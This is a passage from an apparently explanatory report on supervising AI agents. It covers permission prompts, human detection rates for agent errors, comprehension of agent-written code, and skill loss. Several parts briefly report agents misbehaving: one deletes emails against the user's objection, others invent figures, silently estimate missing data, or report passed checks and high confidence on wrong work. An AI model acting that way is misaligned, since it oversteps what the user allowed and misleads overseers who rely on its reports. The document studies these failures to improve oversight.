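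Plan approval could have revealed that the agent's plan included deleting messages, but it wouldn't have made the agent keep to a corrected plan. Supervision by exception partly worked, because she noticed and objected, but it failed because her objection was another message to the model. To interrupt an agent reliably, a user needs a control that ends the program or cuts off its access. An automatic check like auto mode's would have had a good chance of blocking the deletions, since it would have received her instruction to confirm first, though it misses some cases. A final review would have come too late unless she could restore the messages.

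The surest protection would have been an account that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, because that doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. For the same reason, the analyst should not give the agent access to her email, even though her brief tells it not to email anyone and agents usually follow written limits.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

The break-even rule for reviews also works for a single prompt. A prompt is worth the time it takes if that time is less than

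chance that the action is wrong × chance that she notices × time the mistake would cost

Suppose one in 50 of the agent's emails to suppliers contains a serious mistake, the analyst notices half of these mistakes when she reads the emails, and each mistake that goes out takes up 300 minutes. Reading an email before the agent sends it is then worth up to three minutes of her time. At the same rates, a prompt before the agent moves a file in her copy is worth about one second, because she could put the file back in two minutes.

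Each unnecessary prompt also makes the necessary ones less useful. If her chance of noticing a dangerous request falls from 17% to 5%, as it did among the testers, she will catch about 70% fewer of them. In Anthropic's study of other companies' software, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once in 125 actions.

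A workable rule is to ask for permission when an action is hard to undo or goes beyond the task, and when the person can judge it from what the prompt shows. If she can easily undo the action, the agent should go ahead and she can check the result later. If the job never requires the action, the harness should block it. For the analyst's work, this gives:

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
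| Reading invoices and filling in the copy | Allow | She can throw the copy away |
| Changing the original register | Block | The job doesn't require it |
| Emailing a supplier about a disputed invoice | Ask, showing the recipient and full text | She can't take it back, but can judge it in a minute or two |
| Opening files outside the invoice folder | Ask, showing which files and why | The agent may be straying from the task |
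| Paying an invoice or changing bank details | Block, and have a person do it | The possible loss is too large to rest on one click |

Permission prompts don't help much with misunderstandings, which are the more common reason for stepping in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A pause at a natural break is more useful for catching misunderstandings. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 11 preferred to hear from the agent at key milestones. The analyst has already planned a pause after the toner supplier's account. She could add another halfway through the register, when she can check 200 finished rows rather than one proposed action.

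## Checking the finished work for errors

Reviewing the agent's finished work is the last chance to find an error before somebody relies on it. The supplier example assumed that the analyst finds half the errors, which is optimistic compared with many of the rates researchers have measured.

### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often people fix an agent's hidden errors. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up the charges on a member's account. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a function only after it passed automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic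 functionality.

The researchers controlled the agent's first version of the code in each of six tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two (it was wrong but passed the checks), and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment pointed to the problem. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, in varying order, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

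Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The first figure is probably closer to what happens when people don't expect a defect. One participant said that after failing a task that had seemed fine, they thought there might be a trap and checked more thoroughly in the second round.

People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when each person's ratings were compared with each other. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. So it might help the analyst to ask herself whether she checked less carefully than usual, but asking whether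 she feels sure won't help much.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so participants wouldn't necessarily have found the other defects by reading for five more minutes.

Programming skill was associated with success at fixing silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. Using agents a lot may teach people how to get work out of them but not how to check it.

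Visible failures seemed to make people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and across the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. The pattern is plausible but needs a larger test.

### Where the checking went wrong

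Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| They relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| They checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested a requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
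| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| They recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| They fixed it after testing the relevant requirement | 26 |
| They fixed it by reading and editing the code | 2 |

The function for members' charges should have added approved charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancellations, but it ignored refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal this. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero but the function would return the full charge.

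Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round than in the first, but they recognized more defects (54% compared with 31%). The improvement seems to have come from better checks rather than more of them.

People fixed some types of defect far more often than others. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a function that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall rate is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, so a different six could have given quite a different rate.

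### What this detection rate is worth

Over both rounds, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In the supplier example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a review takes 20 minutes and doing the account by hand takes 120. The break-even rule then says that a review pays when

20 < 0.2 × 0.39 × (L − 120)

where L is the cost of a missed error in minutes. This works out at an L of about 374 minutes, up from 320 with a detection rate of one half. The same calculation for the other rates in the experiment gives:

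| Detection rate | Review pays if a missed error costs more than | Doing it by hand is better above |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (hardest defect) | 1,320 minutes | 550 minutes |
| 28% (first round) | 480 | 577 |
| 39% (both rounds) | 374 | 665 |
| 51% (second round) | 314 | 799 |
| 75% (refund defect) | 253 | 1,440 |

Reviewing is never the best choice for errors like the hardest defect, because when a missed error would waste enough time to justify a review, the analyst would do better to work by hand. At 39%, a review is still worthwhile if a missed error wastes 600 minutes, but it reduces the average time for delegating only from 130 minutes to 112, compared with 120 for working by hand.

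These rates come from short Python tasks, so they are at best a rough estimate of her own. She could get a better estimate by having a colleague plant ten errors in an old reconciliation and counting how many she finds.

### Detection rates in other fields

Doctors reviewing AI drafts did worse than the programmers. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 draft replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Some must therefore have edited a draft without fixing the error, so editing a draft doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the facts. Medical Economics reports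 that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

Experience also helps doctors catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced doctors can miss many of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

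Larger errors are easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

The way an agent presents its work may also affect how many errors people catch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed finished answers from a web-search agent to 12 employees of a technology company. The employees recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a text with links to evidence, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between displays, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer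 often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The same team then tested a more polished version of the list on 12 new people. It helped them find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (77%, compared with 73% without it). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without the list), possibly because a row of green check marks can be reassuring even when one of them is wrong.

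Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. Written explanations gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

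*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. This is evidence that reviews fail in law, but it doesn't give a comparable failure rate, because nobody knows how many other invented citations lawyers caught before filing.

Checking can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked them. A garbled word in a transcript is probably easier to spot than a wrong amount in a tidy table. Omissions are harder to find, even in a transcript, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

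### When a check makes the result worse

A reviewer can also overrule correct work. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. A reviewer who objected at the same rates as the *EduPanel* experts would flag 44% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Reversing every flagged decision would correct 22 errors and introduce 95, lowering accuracy from 95% to 87.7%.

In general, reversing decisions on sight improves accuracy only if

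(1 − p) · d > p · f

where p is the share the AI gets right, d the detection rate and f the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects. With d at 0.44 and f at 0.10, the AI has to be right less than about 81% of the time. A reviewer who was useful last year could therefore make a better model's results worse without having changed at all.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, after a correction for small samples.

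The average hides a reversal. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

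In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. People who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no good basis for overruling the machine.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October results cover 420 papers and are much the same. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments also differed in other ways, so the researchers treat this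 as a lead to follow up.

Neither analysis looks separately at people reviewing an agent's finished work, so their averages don't show whether the analyst should check an account. They do cast doubt on the assumption that adding a person always helps.

Bad advice can also make people's judgments worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support helped a great deal, but incorrect support lowered accuracy below what participants achieved without AI. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer might protect against this, though it takes longer.

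People and agents can catch each other's errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the human in its experiments detected only 12% to 26% of the analysis agents' errors, while agents caught the human giving a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. An analyst who disagrees with the agent should consider that she may be the one who is wrong.

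A reviewer is most likely to improve the result when she knows something the agent doesn't, for example that a toner order arrived twice, or when she can compare the work with a source. If a number just looks odd to her, she should investigate before changing it.

### Reviewing a calculation that mishandles refunds

Suppose the finance manager wants to know how much the company spent with each supplier in November. The analyst gives the agent a file of 400 transactions, each marked as approved, refunded or cancelled, with every amount written as a positive number. The agent writes a script that ignores refunds, the same mistake as in the experiment. It returns a neat table and reports that all its checks passed.

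**Write down what would count as wrong before reading the result.** She needs only a few lines:

- A refund doesn't reduce the supplier's total.
- A cancelled charge counts as spending.
- A supplier is missing.

If she reads the table first, she will probably ask whether it looks plausible, and it does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who tested a specific requirement went on to fix the defect in 26 of 40 cases. Those who made only general checks, or none beyond the required ones, did so in none of 29. More skilled people may have chosen better tests, so this doesn't prove that a list would help everyone, but making one takes only two minutes.

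**Make test cases and work out the answers by hand.** Small round numbers are best:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of €100 | €100 | €100 |
| A charge of €100 and a cancelled charge of €40 | €100 | €100 |
| A charge of €100 and a refund of €100 | €0 | €100 |
| A charge of €100 and a refund of €30 | €70 | €100 |

The first two tests pass, so anyone who stopped there would accept the script, but the third reveals the error. She should write down the correct totals before running any tests, because five times in the experiment people misread evidence they had in front of them. She also has to run the tests through the script that produced the table. If she only asks the agent in a chat how it treats refunds, it may describe the correct method even though the script does something else.

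A reviewer can find errors by tracing figures to their sources. For example, a table gives €2,500 for a freight company, but the transaction file shows approved charges of €1,200, €800 and €500, a refund of €500 and a cancelled charge of €300. After the refund, the total should be €2,000.

She found this because she picked a supplier with a refund. If the file contains eight refunds, a random sample of 40 transactions would miss all of them about 43% of the time. It is better to check some unusual or large rows, plus a few random ones for problems she hasn't thought of. She should also start from a few transactions and look for them in the table, since checking only what is in the table can't reveal what the agent left out.

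Tracing a figure means opening its source. The agent that Wang and colleagues caught inventing amounts from scanned bills produced a spreadsheet that looked complete. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent comparing aquarium ticket prices couldn't find the youth price in six runs and estimated it instead, and only three of the six users noticed. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal AI tools that cite real cases for principles those cases don't support, an error that confirming the case exists wouldn't catch.

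**Passed checks are partial evidence.** She can ask whether each check would have failed if the agent had ignored refunds. The agent checked that every supplier appears once and that the supplier totals add up to the grand total, but both checks would still have passed.

Agents catch many errors when they check their own work, but many remain. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They almost always checked their work, and when a check reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong results, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its check misses 39% of errors, passing the check raises the chance that a result is right to about 91% at most. High stated confidence doesn't guarantee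 a correct result either. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design mechanical parts, and one reported 0.95 confidence in a bracket that failed its depth, volume and center-of-mass checks.

A second AI can help reviewers decide where to look for errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper written by an agent and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who had the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Four others, who also had an AI auditor that could search the complete record of the research, found an average of 3.5. The difference is large, but the study had only eight reviewers and tested the researchers' own system.

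AI checkers also miss errors and raise false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a checker for published papers found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and 83% of the problems it reported in a separate set of papers were genuine. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors in Liu and colleagues' legal excerpts, but judging by its overall score, only about four in ten of its warnings were right. The analyst should therefore check what a second AI flags before she changes anything, and still run her own tests for errors it misses.

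**The correction needs testing too.** She tells the agent to subtract refunds, reruns all four tests and recalculates the freight company's total. A hasty fix could make the script subtract cancelled charges as well, which the second test would catch. In four of the 30 cases where participants recognized a defect through a test, they still handed in incorrect code.

She can save the tests and run them on December's script. By then she may have seen several correct tables in a row and be less inclined to look closely.

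## Keeping an understanding of the work the agent did

The analyst can check November's reconciliation thoroughly, find nothing wrong and still not know how the agent produced it. This may not matter until December, when the company pays three freight invoices with a single bank transfer. Under a rule in the agent's plan, each payment can settle only one invoice, so the agent will mark the other two as unpaid and the accounts department may pay them again. The analyst can foresee this only if she remembers that rule, since November's file was correct and gave her no reason to worry.

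Comprehension is how well a person can explain what a particular piece of work contains, how it behaves and why. It differs from general skill, since a trainee who built a spreadsheet by hand could explain every row to an accountant with thirty years' experience who had never seen it. People need comprehension to extend the work, explain it to others and notice when it fails.

### Naur's argument

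Programmers have long thought about this, because they often have to change programs that other people wrote. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, using the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

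Naur listed three things that a programmer with the theory can do and that the documents alone don't make possible. They also work as a test of the analyst's comprehension:

| What the programmer can do | A similar question for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Explain how each part of the program relates to the world | Why are there two toner invoices for the same amount but only one payment? |
| Justify why each part is the way it is | Why does the agent match payments by reference as well as by amount? |
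| Work out how to change the program when the world changes | What has to change now that one transfer can cover three invoices? |

His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it, and had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the group that wrote it. Even so, several of the second group's major proposals made no use of features discussed at length in the documentation, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without guidance from the original group, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

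Naur described a program as dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and people notice the problem only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. The analyst's file could be dead in this sense from the day the agent delivers it.

Naur relied on a few cases that he had seen or heard about first-hand, all involving large programs. They show that good documentation can fail to pass on an understanding of a design, but not how often it fails or whether the same is true of a spreadsheet.

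### Cognitive debt

In *cognitive debt* (February 2026), Storey applied Naur's idea to work done with AI. Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, had taught a course in which student teams built software products. Seven or eight weeks in, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

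This kind of gap is called "cognitive debt", after "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Storey uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding, but others use it for a person's weaker grasp of one program, or for a decline in thinking skills. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between the understanding that a person or team has and the understanding that their work requires. This definition is useful because it excludes harmless ignorance, such as not understanding a script that nobody will ever change or rely on again.

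Some programmers replied to Storey that cognitive debt is just poor engineering, which clear specifications and careful reviews already prevent. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, agreed in principle but argued that AI makes it so easy to add to a program that even a disciplined team may have to slow down deliberately to keep up.

### An experiment with 54 students

Storey's evidence comes from one team that struggled. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) tested the idea in an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column of a five-by-five board.

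The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly and let the student accept or reject the changes. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and offered only short, generic snippets, so students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know they would be asked questions afterward.

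Afterwards, each student answered 12 comprehension questions that a language model had tailored to their own program. They could see none of their code except the snippets in the questions. Agent users had finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on comprehension, which researchers usually consider a large difference.

| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
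|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

When asked which of two equivalent snippets came from their own code, agent users scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. This was the largest difference but perhaps the least worrying, because a person can understand a program without remembering which version it contains. Agent users were also worse at saying what a snippet was for, which matters more.

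The last question is the closest to the analyst's problem with the freight payment, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. So the experiment is good evidence that people who use an agent remember less of the code and are less sure of its purpose, but it doesn't show that they are worse at predicting what the program will do.

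### Why agent users could still extend their code

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a way to win by occupying all four corners, color the symbols and add a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this, so they all had AI help but couldn't hand over the writing of the code.

Agent users did about as well as chatbot users despite their lower comprehension. Adjusted for background knowledge, their scores were about 4 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

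Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that nearly cancelled out. Agent users started with better code, which raised their extension scores by an estimated 18 points. For example, a student whose game couldn't yet detect a winner automatically lost the marks for adding a new way to win. Agent users also understood their code less well, which lowered their scores by an estimated 20 points. When the researchers controlled for how accurate the first version was, agent users did worse on the extension.

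The unadjusted result, which shows no clear disadvantage to using an agent, is more relevant to the next change, because anyone who uses an agent gets both the better starting code and the weaker understanding. The adjusted result may matter more over a longer project, because the agent's head start comes once while poor comprehension could slow down every later change. This is a guess, since the experiment included only one change. The 20 points may also partly reflect other differences between the students, because the researchers didn't assign them to understand their code well or badly.

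### Students' habits

Some agent users understood their code better than others, and the way they reviewed changes was part of the pattern:

| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Average comprehension | Average background score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
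| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Accepting edits file by file may not have caused the 16-point difference in comprehension. The students chose their own habits, and those who went file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for that knowledge, but a conscientious student might both review more carefully and remember more. The groups were also tiny and overlapped, since one student could use several methods. Even the students who went file by file scored below the chatbot users, who averaged about 84% across the four types of question.

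Prompts followed a similar pattern. The nine students who rephrased requirements in technical terms averaged 74.3%, compared with 65.4% for the 25 who copied requirements into the prompt. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5%. They may have asked because they were already lost, but the figure doesn't support the idea that asking for an explanation is enough to understand the code.

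Students could tell that they understood less. Agent users rated their own understanding lower but still preferred the agent. One told Balepur and colleagues, "I didn't have to think at all." Students in the experiment by Chen and colleagues also tended to rate their understanding lower.

### Finding errors in familiar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether comprehension helps people notice faults. In the November study, 35 students, academics and software developers each wrote one short Java method by hand, wrote another with the help of a chat model, Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods and asked participants to find them.

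| Whose code it was | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with the chat model | 80.0% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

People who worked with the chat model understood the code better than a stranger would, but worse than someone who had written all of it. They saved about ten minutes of programming and then spent only half a minute longer searching for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%, and in real work a missed error could easily take up more than ten minutes.

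Participants searched for errors in the same session and knew there were some, so these rates are probably much higher than the analyst could expect a month later. They also said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in code written with the model. Memory fades, so the advantage of having written the code may shrink with time.

Unlike some other studies, an experiment with 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues found that those who used AI understood the code about as well as those who didn't (cited in Oertel and colleagues). Within the AI group, however, people who let the AI steer them did well only while they had access to it.

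### Ten experienced developers

Students may lack the experience to follow an agent's work. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten developers who had at least three years' professional experience and used AI every day. In March, the developers spent up to two hours and 15 minutes using GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines. The researchers counted how many of 136 automated tests each developer's code passed, then scored each developer's explanations of the first two tasks out of 14.

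Eight of the ten developers were in the top half of the group for both performance and understanding, or in the bottom half for both. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, admitting, "I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

The four developers who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of the session looking at the code. They spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent work, and they checked the running application more than the others. The four who did poorly on both spent more time reading code, though one person accounted for most of that. Developers with low understanding asked the agent to check its own work more often, in 21.9% of prompts compared with 15.2%.

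Watching an agent search and edit may show developers how the parts of a program connect, which a finished file doesn't. But in a sample of ten, it's just as possible that developers who already understood the task found the agent easier to follow. Qiao and colleagues describe the patterns as specific to this sample.

### Doing the task with the person

An agent could also leave some of the steps to the user. Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, built two assistants for Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to do the whole task. The other gave illustrated instructions and offered to automate only simple steps, such as sorting a column.

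Twenty people tried both a guided assistant and an automatic one. With the guided assistant, they completed an average of 88.5% of the spreadsheet work and 55% of the design work. With the automatic one, they completed 35% and 20%, and nobody finished a task. Sixteen said the guided assistant was better for learning the steps, and 11 felt dependent on the automatic one.

The automatic assistant used GPT-4 and made many mistakes, such as coloring a whole spreadsheet instead of the values above 40. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about an agent that usually succeeds. The researchers also asked people whether they had learned but didn't test their understanding.

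The experiment is more informative about what happens when automation fails. People made 192 attempts to adjust or repair things with the automatic assistant and 89 with the guided one. One said of the automatic assistant, "I felt helpless and couldn't understand what went wrong." Six people still preferred it, most of them men who worked in computing. One of them didn't care how to draw shapes in Figma and only wanted a template to improve. The automatic assistant seems a sensible choice for someone who can judge the result and never needs to know the steps.

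### Proposed remedies

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners, and collected many suggestions for keeping up with an agent's work:

- **Explaining back.** A developer can't add a change to the shared code until they can explain how it works, how it could fail and why they chose that approach.
- **Quizzes.** The agent asks questions about the code it has written and blocks the change until the developer can answer them.
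- **Smaller changes.** Nobody generates more than they can review in one sitting.
- **Walkthroughs.** Team members regularly explain parts of the system to each other, including parts they didn't write.
- **Written reasons.** The team records why it made a decision, since the code shows only the outcome.

These suggestions come from experience, and the review doesn't test them. *Cognitive Tours* (2026) describes a tool Storey built for guided walkthroughs. It links users' needs, design decisions, code and tests along a path people can follow. AI can suggest stops and flag outdated ones, but people decide what matters and write the explanation, because Storey expects them to learn from that effort. She demonstrates the tool on its own code, which shows how it works but not whether people understand more after using it.

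Research on memory gives some reason to think quizzes would help. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people. Participants who relied on an external aid did better at the time but remembered less in a surprise test. The loss almost disappeared when people had to rely on the aid but knew a test was coming. The students in Balepur's experiment didn't know about the questions, so a warning might have narrowed the gap. However, remembering material for a test is simpler than understanding a program, and the exercises that Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tried with people reviewing plans had mixed results.

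A quiz also needs the right questions, because a developer could memorize function names and pass without being able to change the program. Naur's three abilities are a better basis for questions. The analyst could spend five minutes answering the questions in the table above from memory, then check her answers against the file and its sources. She should answer before asking the agent, because it is easy to agree with a fluent explanation.

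Understanding the work isn't always worth even five minutes. If there is a one in ten chance that she will have to change or explain it later, and understanding it now would save her an hour when she does, it is worth up to six minutes of her time. The chance is much higher for a reconciliation that she repeats every month, and close to zero for the 400 renamed scans.

### If the agent can explain and repair the work

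A strong objection is that understanding the work no longer matters much. An agent can read a program in moments, explain any part of it and fix what breaks. Programmers have always relied on code libraries they never read. The developer who looked at no files still passed 112 tests. Naur wrote that a new team could revive a dead program by rebuilding its theory, but he was thinking of slow, expensive human work.

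One step in Naur's argument is also weaker now. He held that a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that nobody can write rules for this, just as nobody can write rules for recognizing a face or a tune. Computers now recognize both without hand-written rules. So even if Naur was right about the rules, it doesn't follow that only a person can hold the theory of a program.

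Willison (2026), in *Interactive explanations*, thinks that if code only fetches some data and puts it in a standard format, people can try it out, glance over it and ignore the details. But he argues that when the core of an application becomes a black box, people can't reason about it confidently, so new features become harder to plan and work eventually slows down.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey warns that teams can use AI to produce documentation without ever understanding the system. The documentation makes them appear to understand it, so the gap in their understanding is harder to detect. Someone who doesn't know the work also can't easily tell a correct explanation from a wrong one.

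The reasons for a decision may also be missing from everything the agent can read. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues points out that a departing engineer leaves notes and colleagues who remember, whereas the knowledge in an AI session disappears when the session ends. An agent that finds the one-payment rule in December can describe what the rule does but may have to guess why it is there. If it guesses wrong, it could drop the rule to fix the freight invoices and mark both toner invoices as paid. This is a better argument for writing reasons down, which would help the next agent as well as the next person, than for making somebody understand every line.

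The experiments don't settle the dispute, because they tested people on tasks that an agent might have done for them. Balepur and colleagues, for example, deliberately took the agent away for the extension. A better test would let people keep their agents for several months of changes, require some people to pass comprehension checks along the way, and count the silent defects in each group's work. Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to let the agent keep track of details that it can look up and that automated tests cover. The analyst should still know the rules that decide what counts as paid, unpaid or duplicate, because she has to answer for those decisions and may have information that the agent lacks.

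The agent could probably rewrite the payment rule in a minute, but she will ask it to only if she sees the freight transfer and realizes that the rule no longer fits.

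## Keeping the skill and judgement to work without the agent

The analyst spent years matching payments by hand, so she has a good chance of noticing when a payment rule no longer fits. Her skill could fade if she stops using it, while a trainee who is given the agent on his first day may never learn what an odd payment looks like. These two harms need different evidence, because researchers can compare an expert with her own earlier performance but can only compare a trainee with someone who learned another way.

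The first harm appeared before chatbots, in robotic surgery. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research finding that when robots let the expert surgeon control the operation from a console, trainees had less to do and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

Both harms matter even if the agent is always available, because a person needs skill to supervise it. Anthropic's 2025 survey of its engineers called this the "paradox of supervision", because using AI well requires skills that using AI may weaken. A survey can't show whether anyone's skills have changed, but the experiment with planted defects gives this worry some support. Better programmers fixed more silent defects, while people with more experience of agents did not.

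### Why good output says little about skill

Unaided performance is how well a person does a kind of task with the AI taken away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in it as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is a person's unaided ability before a period of using AI and K₁ is their ability afterwards, including what they still remember later and can apply to new problems. The quality of the work they produce with AI is a separate quantity, and it can rise while ΔK is zero or negative.

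AI companies can observe millions of conversations and the work they produce, but they can't observe ΔK. Experiments can measure ΔK, but usually with about a thousand people at most. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, because the large datasets mostly show people using skill they already have and don't show whether anyone is forming new skill. Similarly, an employer who judges the trainee by his finished reconciliations can't tell whether he is gaining skill.

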